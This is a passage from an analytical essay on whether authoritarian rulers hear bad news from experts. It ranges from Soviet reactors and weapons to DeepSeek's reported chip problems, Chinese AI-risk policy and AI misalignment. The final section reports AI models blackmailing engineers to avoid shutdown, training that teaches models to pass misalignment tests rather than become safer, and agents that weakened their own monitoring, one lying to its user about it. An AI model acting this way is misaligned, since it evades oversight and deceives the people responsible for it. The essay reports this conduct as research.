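Many of these ideas were old. The first design, in 1965, included richer fuel and rods long enough to cover the whole core, and specialists proposed a faster shutdown system in 1976. So a lack of solutions did not cause the delay, and the quickest repair, to stop raising the rods all the way, needed hardly any new equipment.

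### Why nobody fixed the reactor earlier

Physicists measured the control-rod effect, reported it and proposed solutions, and there is no sign that anyone punished them, so fear of punishment does not explain much of what happened. As with Soyuz 1, the engineers' doubts reached the people who could have acted on them.

Those people had less reason to press the matter. The chief designer or a ministry official who insisted on repairs would have had to admit that his reactor broke the state's safety rules, and some of the work would have taken power stations out of service. If he let the matter drop, the flaw would show only when somebody shut down a reactor with almost all its rods raised. If he expected this to happen once in a thousand reactor-years, the chance of it happening within five years, with 15 RBMKs running, would be about 7 per cent. Under the reporting condition introduced earlier,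 he would speak up only if doing so would harm him less than 7 per cent as much as having the flaw come out and investigators trace it to him.

Even if the flaw showed, investigators might not blame him. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect after the Leningrad accident and the operators after Chernobyl. So the true figure in his calculation was probably well below 7 per cent.

He may also have misjudged the danger. INSAG-7 describes a widespread belief that the conditions in which the rods became dangerous would never occur. The 1991 commission thought the designers knew about the flaws but had never calculated the possible consequences. Soviet computers were badly out of date, and a realistic model of such a large core became available only shortly before the accident. This explanation is convincing for the years before 1983 but less so afterwards, because a physicist does not need a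 detailed model to worry about an emergency button that speeds up a reactor.

Cost influenced the RBMK's design from the beginning, and removing the absorbers saved fuel. RBMK stations supplied a large share of the electricity in their regions, so the designers made most emergency signals reduce power gradually instead of shutting the reactor down completely at once. When planners chose a reactor for Chernobyl in the 1960s, the RBMK had the worst technical and economic figures of the three candidates, but its equipment was the easiest to obtain.

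Secrecy made things worse, since one ministry designed the reactors, another ran Chernobyl, and they shared little about accidents. After the explosion, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, complained to the Politburo that the nuclear industry kept everything secret from the Central Committee, and that even the sites of power stations "were not decided by the government". Smirnov and Zubok find his accusations strange, and he was wrong about Chernobyl's site, which the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers had jointly confirmed in February 1967. But he may have been right that nobody told the party leaders about the control rods. The commission's history of the 1983 measurements describes the news passing between institutes and power stations but doesn't mention anyone sending it to the Politburo.

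Companies and agencies in democracies have ignored similar warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at an American reactor in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread their instruments. In early 1978 an engineer at the company that designed the reactor wrote memos asking for clearer instructions for operators. The company had not sent out those instructions when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in March 1979 and part of the core melted. In January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, engineers at the firm that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

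The United States was quicker to make the causes public. A presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island in seven months, and another reported on *Challenger* in less than five. The Soviet commission that held the RBMK's designers responsible did not report until 1991. According to the IAEA, the American nuclear industry made far-reaching changes after Three Mile Island, while the Soviet Union did not act on the lessons.

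## How China's government has received bad news about AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked the AI industry with R1, a model it had trained on chips from the American firm Nvidia. Its successor, R2, was due in May but did not appear. In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei, and that the attempt had failed.

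### DeepSeek's failed training run

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises the newspaper's account, in which DeepSeek had persistent technical problems with Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers came to help, but the team never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions). People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had worse connections between chips and worse software.

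The story depends on unnamed people, three of them according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Earlier, in June, The Information, an American news site, had instead blamed the delay on American limits on sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It also reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was still dissatisfied with R2's performance, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025). All of this could be true, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's. But a company with a disappointing model could also find it convenient to blame chips that officials had pressed it to use.

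Neither report explains how officials learned of the failure or what they said about it. Officials could see that R2 had not been released, but as with Korolev's missile that would not leave the pad, it was unclear who was at fault. DeepSeek and Huawei each had a reason to blame the other.

DeepSeek's later statements reveal little about how well Ascend works for training. DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026, and within hours Huawei announced that V4-Flash, the cheaper version, had been trained partly on its chips. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. An unnamed American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. An AFP story on TechCentral.ie mentions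 reports that smugglers had taken thousands of these chips apart in other countries and brought them into China, which Nvidia called "farfetched". The United States bans the export of those chips to China, so if the official was right, DeepSeek had good reason to keep quiet about which chips it used, regardless of what it thought of Huawei.

In June 2026 the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, announced that a Huawei-led team had refined a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team had done post-training, which adjusts a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text and normally needs far less computing than that initial training. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese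 chipmakers were still struggling with training.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again in 2027, training its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese financial newspaper.

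The state-run Global Times has since acknowledged some of the difficulty. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models on Ascend. The newspaper's report, Chu (2026), *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, mentions the "high barriers and slow returns" that Chinese chips had faced for years. The newspaper had a solution to announce by then, which makes it easier to admit a problem.

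### What officials did about the chips

At first the government pushed companies further away from Nvidia. A few days before the Financial Times story, it warned them not to buy the H20, citing concerns about security and quality (Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025)). In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, but China restricted purchases of that chip too.

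In July 2026 the government relented a little and told DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000, while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Each company had to explain why it needed Nvidia's chips instead of Chinese ones. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to ease a shortage of training capacity while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

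This requirement rewards companies for reporting failure. In the engineer's choice described earlier, B was what the engineer lost by being honest. Here B is negative, because a company that can show that Ascend is not good enough may now receive better chips. The company will therefore report the problem even if nobody would otherwise have found out. But a company whose Ascend chips work well enough has the same reason to complain about them, so officials need some way to check.

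Officials can learn from prices, without asking an engineer, that Chinese chips still fall short of Nvidia's. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Scarcity explains much of the increase, but buyers would hardly pay so much if a Chinese chip could do the same work.

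China's government still held back. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product line in its third quarter but then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

This evidence does not show that China's leaders were misinformed. They could have known that Huawei's chips were worse than Nvidia's and still kept Nvidia's out, because Huawei needs sales to fund better chips. The change in July suggests that officials had accepted that Chinese chips could not yet do everything. There is no evidence that DeepSeek's failed run persuaded them, or that they heard about it from DeepSeek.

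### Official warnings about loss of control

On 25 April 2025, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Communist Party's Politburo, which is made up of the country's most senior officials, that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He was speaking at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. State media published a summary of the session, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

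Most of his remarks were about how China could win in AI. He wanted breakthroughs in basic research, more computing power and better chips, and told the Politburo that China must "face disparities head-on". According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, DeepSeek's success was the obvious reason for the session.

The Politburo always invites at least one outside expert to lecture at these sessions, so scientists have a way to speak directly to the leaders. In April 2025 the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The summary records that the members "listened studiously", but not what he told them about risk.

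Official language about control can also be misleading. In the same summary, Xi calls for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. He then asks for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. So an official who worries about control may be thinking of American export bans rather than AI that its owner can't control.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's most influential AI standards body released on 15 September 2025, is less ambiguous. The first version, released a year earlier, mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme scenario. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it listed this risk among indirect social and environmental effects, along with lost jobs and students who rely too heavily on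 AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. They read the framework as a guide to what China's technical experts and policy advisers think.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the change in a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator. The state newspaper China Daily reports his view that the main goal had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping AI under human control. He wrote that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity.

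Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" (Xi, 2026, published by Xinhua as *Full text*). He said AI must always stay under human control, according to China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Under the same heading, he objected to countries that define national security too broadly in AI, probably a complaint about American export controls.

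These statements make it safer for a Chinese scientist to talk about loss of control. In 1954, Malenkov's rivals could accuse him of contradicting party doctrine, but a scientist who warns about uncontrollable AI today can quote Xi. A general warning embarrasses no one, though, while someone reporting a danger would have to name a model, perhaps one from a company the government is proud of. Xi names no model or company in his published remarks to the Politburo, and what officials tell him privately about particular models is unknown.

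### What Chinese developers disclose

By late 2025 several developers had published frontier safety policies, which state the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such developers. None is Chinese, but one is G42, from the United Arab Emirates, so a company in an authoritarian state can publish such a policy. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) names a policy for each of the five American companies it covers but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Companies can test models without publishing a policy, so these lists are weak evidence about what the Chinese developers do internally.

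Some Chinese institutions have published troubling results. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two AI models software tools and told them to make working copies of themselves. A model from Alibaba succeeded in nine trials out of ten, and one from the American company Meta in five. The models were following instructions, so the results do not show that either would copy itself unprompted. Still, the researchers reported a danger in a leading Chinese company's model and did so under their own names.

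In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks from AI. The laboratory used it to test Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a "red line", but some reasoning models crossed a lower warning line for self-replication or for deception and scheming.

DeepSeek acknowledged in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that users could trick the model into giving dangerous advice, such as plans for making explosives. That warning is about people misusing R1, not about R1 deceiving its developers.

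It is unclear whether any Chinese company has delayed a release because its model behaved dangerously or deceptively. The reported reasons for R2's delay were problems with chips and the model's performance. If a company quietly held back a dangerous model, outsiders would have difficulty distinguishing that from an ordinary delay.

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers let anyone download their models, which makes hidden flaws more likely to become known. Foreign researchers can test the models and publish what they find, and Chinese officials cannot stop them. But by then other people have copies that the developer cannot take back.

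Employees who want to report a danger before release may need legal protection. In March 2025, scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed whistleblower protections in the third version of their draft AI law, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The draft was the scholars' own proposal and had no legal force.

### Pressures on candour

Chinese developers also have to keep their models politically acceptable. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, companies should keep a bank of questions that a model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on.

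The guidance turns an ideological demand into an engineering target. This gives companies practice in testing and correcting their models' behaviour, which could also help with other kinds of misbehaviour. But it may make it harder for engineers to report that nobody can reliably control a model, because they would also be admitting that it might criticise the party.

Early in 2025 American news organisations reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. The aim was apparently to protect secrets, but such limits also reduce contact with foreign colleagues who might notice a mistake. Kampani saw this problem in secret weapons programmes. Chinese researchers are not completely cut off, since *Nature* sent DeepSeek's paper to outside reviewers.

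Some evidence from outside AI suggests that Xi does not hear everything. In April 2023 Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, who commanded the US Office of Naval Intelligence, said there were "strong indications" that Xi did not know all that his security forces were doing, and that bad news was sometimes "adulterated on the way up". Elisabeth Braw, a columnist writing for the American think tank CEPA, suggests that Xi does not know about such things as the harassment of foreign fishermen. Studeman gave no details, and an American intelligence officer has an interest in making Xi look badly informed.

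The missile forces are a more serious case. In July 2023 Xi replaced the two most senior officers of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, with men from the navy and the air force. Six months later Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had connected the purge to corruption so bad that some missiles held water instead of fuel and some silos had lids that did not work properly. The claim about water may be a misunderstanding, because many of China's missiles burn solid fuel and "adding water" is a Chinese expression for padding or faking something.

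If the rest is true, officers hid serious faults from a ruler who badly needed the missiles to work. A missile in a silo may never get a decisive test without a war. In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, the first such launch in more than forty years, but one successful flight is little evidence that the lid of a silo in the western desert will open.

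Xi eventually found out about the corruption, and the officers he removed were accused of corruption, not of bringing him bad news. A purge like this can help for a while. In his first months, a new commander can report faults at little risk to himself because he can blame them on his predecessor, but after two years he is responsible for them. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including Wang Houbin, the admiral Xi had brought in to clean up the Rocket Force.

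## When bad news reached the ruler and when it did not

Mao and Saddam both wanted a nuclear arsenal, but only Mao's scientists admitted that they were behind schedule. Comparing the two programs gives some idea of why.

In the 1930s, Soviet engineers tried to power aircraft with steam turbines. The state spent tens of millions of roubles and never got a usable engine. The economist Harrison (2003) reconstructs the attempt from ministry and army archives in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*.

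| Episode | Kind of report | Decisive test | Independent evidence | Protector | Could the ruler replace the experts? | Cost of acting on the news | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet steam-powered aircraft, 1936–39 | Failure | A flight, with no date | Rival engineers | A minor minister | Partly | Ending the work | Officials ended it by 1939 |
| Soviet air force, 1941 | Failure | None before the war | Accidents | None | Yes | Admitting the aircraft were bad | Rychagov dismissed, later shot |
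| Soviet genetics, 1948 | Ideological objection | None | Foreign research | Yuri Zhdanov, who recanted | Yes, with Lysenko's followers | Giving up Lysenko's promises | Lysenko won |
| Soviet physics, 1949 | Ideological objection | First bomb, due that year | American bombs | Vavilov, perhaps Beria | Hardly | Cancelling a conference | Conference never met |
| Soviet uranium enrichment, 1948–51 | Failure | Measured samples | Outside chemists | Beria, who also threatened | Hardly | Machinery and time | Beria sent help |
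| Soviet "tube" hydrogen bomb, 1948–54 | Failure | None scheduled | A second group | Kurchatov | Hardly | Dropping a design | Dropped after about six years |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Failure | Test flights | Telemetry, rival designers | Khrushchev | Hardly | Delay | Engineers fixed it |
| Soviet bomb tests, 1961 | Danger | None | Fallout from earlier tests | Kurchatov, until he died in 1960 | Partly | Giving up the tests | Khrushchev refused |
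| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Failure, with a risk to life | Three uncrewed missions, which all went wrong | 101 recorded anomalies | None for the dissenters | Partly | Delay in an anniversary year | Komarov died |
| RBMK reactors, 1975–86 | Danger | None likely to show the flaw | Measurements in 1983 | None | Partly | Repairs, and admitting broken rules | Main repairs came after Chernobyl |
| Chinese harvests, 1958–59 | Failure | None | Food shortages | None | Yes | Abandoning the Great Leap | Famine |
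| Dongfeng-2 missile, 1962 | Failure | Test flight | The visible crash | Nie and Zhou | Hardly | New test facilities | Engineers fixed it |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb, 1964–65 | Failure | Bomb tests to come | Little | Nie and Zhou | Hardly | Time and a lower yield | Zhou's committee accepted it |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment, 1985–90 | Failure | None for years | Little | None | Hardly | New methods or managers | Saddam misled |

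The entries are judgements, and some could have gone either way. China's recent dealings with its AI companies are not included because outsiders do not know what officials heard.

In four episodes, leaders learned of a failure and helped the engineers fix it: the Soviet enrichment plant, the R-7, the Dongfeng-2 and the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Four conditions held in each case. A test or measurement was going to expose the failure anyway, the engineers were hard to replace, someone powerful supported them, and they were asking for time or equipment, which let the ruler keep his programme. None of the other reports of failure met all four.

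### Why need was not enough

Stalin needed good aircraft in 1941 and Saddam needed enriched uranium, but neither made it safe to tell him about problems. A country can also develop a bomb without its ruler's enthusiasm. In McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, Fuhrmann accepts Hymans's point that officials in France, India and Israel kept nuclear projects moving while their leaders had doubts.

*"Ideologically Correct" Science* (Gordin, Grunden and colleagues, 2003) compares six regimes, from revolutionary France to Mao's China. It finds that military needs often defeated attempts to make science fit an ideology, and concludes that a regime which needs its scientists "will do what it has to in order to harness them".

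Their own account of Nazi Germany is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. In its first year the regime forced out perhaps 15 per cent of the country's scientists on racial and political grounds, whatever their expertise. It could do so partly because competent scientists it found acceptable soon filled the vacancies. Later, when the regime wanted weapons, the advocates of "Aryan physics" lost influence to established scientists such as Werner Heisenberg, who offered to work on nuclear weapons. The regime's need for weapons protected physics from an ideological objection, but not the Jewish physicists.

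A ruler can also use an engineer's skills without listening to him. Korolev worked on rocket engines for the Soviet state in a prison design bureau, where he was in no position to complain.

Even a democracy can punish an expert with little harm to its work when it has others. In 1954 the American Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Scientific groups predicted a mass exodus from the weapons laboratories, but Gordin and colleagues find that few scientists left. Younger ones needed jobs, and most research money came from the military.

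### Tests that nobody had to pass

In August 1936 Mikhail Kaganovich, a senior official in the aircraft industry, lost patience with the steam engineers. He said he had offered one of them a heavy bomber, which the engineer could smash to pieces as long as he first got it 100 metres off the ground. Another had built a turbine but had no boiler to run it. "I can't sit for three years and see no results," Kaganovich told them. Getting the bomber off the ground would have been a decisive test, but Kaganovich set no date for it, and the work continued for another two or three years.

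A test also has to involve the faulty part. RBMK reactors produced electricity every day, but this did not test their control rods in an emergency shutdown.

Soyuz 1 is harder to explain, because everyone on the state commission knew that all three uncrewed missions had gone wrong. The designers had made changes since then, and most of them said the spacecraft was ready, but nobody had to prove it with another uncrewed flight. A failed test is much more useful if the rules require a successful one before people go on board. The Soviet government had set a similar rule for the R-7, which needed a successful test before it could carry Sputnik.

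### Evidence from people with something to gain

Beria could check his engineers' reports against informers, rival teams and stolen American designs. Few other officials had so many ways to check. The Chinese hydrogen bomb project shows that a leader can sometimes do without such evidence, since Zhou relied largely on what his own scientists told him.

Second opinions most often came from rivals, who were hardly neutral. Late in 1937 the defence industry asked Vladimir Uvarov, who was designing a gas turbine, to review another team's engine, which combined steam and gas. He recommended ending the work because other projects already covered it. Uvarov was well qualified to judge, and later designed the first Soviet turboprop engine. But he was competing for the same money, and an official who knew little about turbines could not easily tell whether the review was expert advice or an attack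 on a competitor.

Officials often got their evidence about foreign work from the same people who had a stake in the projects. Harrison's *The Market for Inventions*, a study of Soviet experimental aircraft engines, describes how designers followed the foreign press. If it reported work on a new engine, they asked for money to catch up. If the reports stopped, they argued that foreigners must be working in secret, and asked for money again.

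A customer may be a better judge of a product than its maker. An army that will have to fight with a weapon has more reason to look for faults than the factory that made it. Harrison and Markevich's *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* studies the contracts under which the Soviet defence ministry bought weapons from industry between 1930 and 1950. The ministry that ran Chernobyl was also a customer, but it knew far less about the reactor than the designers did.

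A ruler can also ignore good evidence for a long time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Peering in at Soviet Science*, the historian Loren Graham thinks facts finally ruined Lysenko in the 1960s, as Western farmers outperformed Soviet ones and Western biologists proved him wrong about genes. But Khrushchev liked Lysenko and kept funding him. The state restored genetics only in 1965, after Khrushchev lost power.

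### When protectors lost favour

Nie could do much less for China's missile engineers once the Cultural Revolution began. Even physicists who had worked on the hydrogen bomb were vulnerable. Gordin and colleagues describe a group in Beijing who, after Mao remarked that matter was infinitely divisible, developed a theory that particles such as protons consist of smaller ones. Radicals still criticised some of them and kept the group from presenting the theory at an international meeting. The historians infer that bomb work protected scientists less under Mao than under Stalin.

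Having a protector could itself be dangerous, as Korolev and his colleagues found after Stalin turned on Marshal Tukhachevsky in 1937.

Beria lasted longer, and physicists appealed to him in writing. Holloway (2017), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, describes a 1952 letter in which leading nuclear scientists complained to Beria about an article attacking quantum mechanics. They warned that such attacks would harm the teaching of physics and therefore the atomic project. The letter makes it easier to believe that Kurchatov gave a similar, undocumented warning in 1949.

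### Asking for a repair or asking to stop

Engineers found it much easier to report that a part needed work than to say that the whole programme should end. In December 1937 Sinev, the head of one steam-turbine bureau, wrote a memorandum listing six projects in four institutes. None had produced an aircraft engine. Sinev blamed the small scale of the work, proposed bringing the groups together in Moscow, and wanted another 10 million roubles. A month later he argued that the research might also help ships and locomotives.

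His superiors had their own reason to continue. Harrison explains it with an invented project that should take two years, at 100,000 roubles a year. Success would be worth a million roubles, and officials put its chance at 25 per cent. The expected gain is then

0.25 × 1,000,000 − 200,000 = 50,000

so they approve it. Two years later there is no result, and the designers ask for one more year. The officials now put the chance of success at only 20 per cent. But they can't recover the first 200,000 roubles, so they weigh only the cost of the extra year:

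0.20 × 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 100,000

The project is less promising than before, yet continuing it looks twice as attractive as starting it did. The same calculation can justify a fourth year and a fifth, so an official who reasons this way can continue a bad project even when his engineers don't flatter him.

Dictatorships did sometimes abandon unpromising projects. The Soviet Union gave up on steam aircraft by 1939, while American and British companies were still working on them in about 1943, and Harrison considers the decision timely. But the engineers had not recommended it. In Harrison's account of the wider search for new engines, officials usually kept paying until their patience ran out, and then "the money stopped and heads rolled". Engineers who expected this had a strong incentive to promise results within a year.

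Some honest advice called into question far more than one project. Holloway points out that the geneticists' hybrid crops needed fresh seed delivered to collective farms every year, amid rural chaos. Lysenko's methods avoided this problem and implied no criticism of collectivisation. Stalin could not easily take the geneticists' side without admitting that his farms were too disorganised to use their seed.

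People who report a danger often also ask the ruler to give something up, as Sakharov did when he told Khrushchev to cancel the tests of 1961. The RBMK reactor is an exception, since the quickest repair would have cost the state little but embarrassed the designers. In such cases, a ruler may never hear a warning he would gladly have acted on, because the people between him and the engineers have more to lose than he does.

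### How far the cases can be trusted

Historians know most about the projects that succeeded. Harrison counted roughly 30 major Soviet projects on new kinds of aircraft engine between 1932 and 1946: 13 on jets, ten on steam and seven on rockets. Only two of the jet projects had produced a workable engine by 1946. Yet historians have given the most attention to the rocket projects, the smallest group, because Korolev and Glushko later became famous.

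Studying only successful projects can make candour look more useful than it was. Suppose engineers were honest in 20 of 30 projects and hid bad news in the other ten, and one project in five succeeded in each group. Four of the honest projects and two of the others would have succeeded. Someone who studied only those six would find honesty in two-thirds of them and might think it had helped, although it made no difference.

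The sources have a similar bias. Engineers wrote many of the memoirs, often after the regime had softened or fallen. Harrison finds that designers' memoirs report quarrels honestly but tend to blame them on ignorant, distrustful officials. The archives also record bad behaviour by designers. At the 1936 meeting, Kaganovich learned that an engineer who was supposed to help with one steam turbine had been unable to get a pass to the site for a year because the teams were jealous of one another.

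The annual reports of Korolev's rocket institute for 1937 and 1938, the years of the arrests, are missing from the archives. Somebody removed them in the 1960s, apparently on the instructions of the Academy of Sciences, and nobody has traced them.

Fourteen episodes are also too few to separate one cause from another, especially as ten of them are Soviet. The R-7 had a test, rival designers, a patient ruler and engineers who were hard to replace, so nobody can say which of these mattered most. Whether someone counts as a protector is partly a matter of opinion. Hymans faced this problem with his own cases, and admits in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable that other researchers would find it hard to repeat his judgements about state institutions.

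Historians disagree about how much politics affects science. Gordin and colleagues conclude that no ideology, including liberal democracy, has driven science better than the others. Holloway (2017), in *Totalitarianism and Science*, calls both Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union leaders in science. Josephson (2005), in *Totalitarian Science and Technology*, argues that politics shapes research everywhere, but that closed political systems put citizens and the environment at the greatest risk. These views are compatible, because a country can do excellent physics and still ignore reports of danger. Holloway, for example, lists limits on public discussion of reactor safety among the things that held Soviet science back.

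Officials could not tell good designers from bad ones, and the pay attracted both. Harrison thinks the risk of arrest may have put off mediocre designers, while the most dedicated carried on. This is possible, but the police arrested good designers as well as bad, and fear also set colleagues against one another. At one rocket bureau that closed in 1939, the staff denounced each other and their director, who went to prison.

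Stalin's bomb project had plenty of money and foreign help, whose effects are the hardest to separate from those of candour. Kikoin might have been as vague as Jafar if the project's enrichment plant had been the only way to get a bomb, as Jafar's separators nearly were for Saddam.

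## Would a ruler who depends on AI hear that it is misaligned?

A bomb with a badly designed detonator fails its test whatever the engineers have told the ruler. But an AI system may behave well during testing and differently afterwards, so even honest engineers could misinform the ruler about it.

### The argument in *Alignment to Evil*

In *Alignment to Evil*, tetraspace imagines an authoritarian taking over an organisation that is building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). If the researchers learn to make the AI reliably pursue whatever aim they choose, the ruler will have them make his own power its aim.

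A ruler may not live long enough to depend on an AI. Aligning one is a very precise technical problem, and tetraspace argues that a ruler who fires people for bringing gloomy news about it will not solve it, so his AI will kill him along with everyone else. But tetraspace also thinks he could succeed by hiring people who are both loyal and competent, and gives the example of the nuclear physicists who built Stalin's bomb.

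This example leaves out much of what kept the Soviet physicists honest. Iraq's nuclear scientists were competent enough to record their failures accurately in monthly reports, but Saddam still did not learn how little they had achieved. The Soviet physicists had to explode a bomb in front of Beria, who could also check their work against a stolen American design. A ruler could not check a superintelligence against a stolen design for an aligned one, because nobody has such a design.

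People who are both loyal and competent are also harder to find in AI than in physics, because the ruler has reason to fear the best AI engineers. A metallurgist's skill is little use in a coup, but an engineer who controls the ruler's most powerful AI could use it to plan one, or give it secret instructions.

Some of the ruler's loyal experts might dislike him. tetraspace describes a group devoted to human survival whose members realise that the ruler will hire somebody incompetent if they refuse to serve him. They therefore serve him faithfully and avoid anything that might destroy the world. The essay compares them to White House staff who taped together documents that President Trump tore up. Because the staff repaired the records, he faced no legal consequences and kept tearing up documents.

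Engineers who fix safety problems in secret would improve the ruler's chances of getting an AI that works, but they might leave him no better informed. If he sets a deadline too short for proper safety tests, engineers who complain may lose their jobs. If they instead say nothing, run the tests at night and fix the problems they find, the AI works and he concludes that the deadline was reasonable. He may then set a shorter one for the next system.

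### Why dictators might fear their own AI

In an interview by Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says he thinks AI is especially dangerous to dictators and advises them, "Don't rush to embrace AI." He notes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In his view, a dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate that will be far more powerful than he is and that he cannot control.

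In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to an AI takeover. In a dictatorship, he says, an AI "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual", while one that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

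Harari also says that manipulating such a person would be easy, but attempts to influence Stalin had mixed results. Lysenko got his way by writing to him about Yuri Zhdanov, while Kapitza's letters about Beria achieved little. The comparison of institutions is more convincing, since an AI is more likely to be caught if it has to deceive several bodies with different interests than if it has to deceive a single office.

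AI could also give a ruler better information. Harari notes that Soviet officials could not analyse all the information that reached the centre, and that AI might be able to. A ruler would then probably have an AI summarise his officials' reports, including their reports about the AI. Stalin similarly read about the bomb project in Beria's memoranda, but he also received letters that Kapitza sent him separately.

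tetraspace and Harari disagree about how bad the result would be. Harari thinks it extremely unlikely that a computer will decide to kill everyone, and expects the careless dictator to become a puppet. Either outcome would be a disaster for the ruler, so he ought to want to know if his AI is misaligned.

### What news of misalignment looked like in 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that AI models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers who were going to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

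The obvious method was to train a model on dilemmas much like those in the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with almost three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 per cent.

Training an AI on cases like those in a misalignment test did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

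The researchers got better results by training a model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This model improved just as much on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the material, and it also did better in a broader assessment. So a good score can mean that a model has improved or only that it has learned to pass the test, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which.

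More worryingly, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own), while doing routine programming work, had weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), each agent had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not done so.

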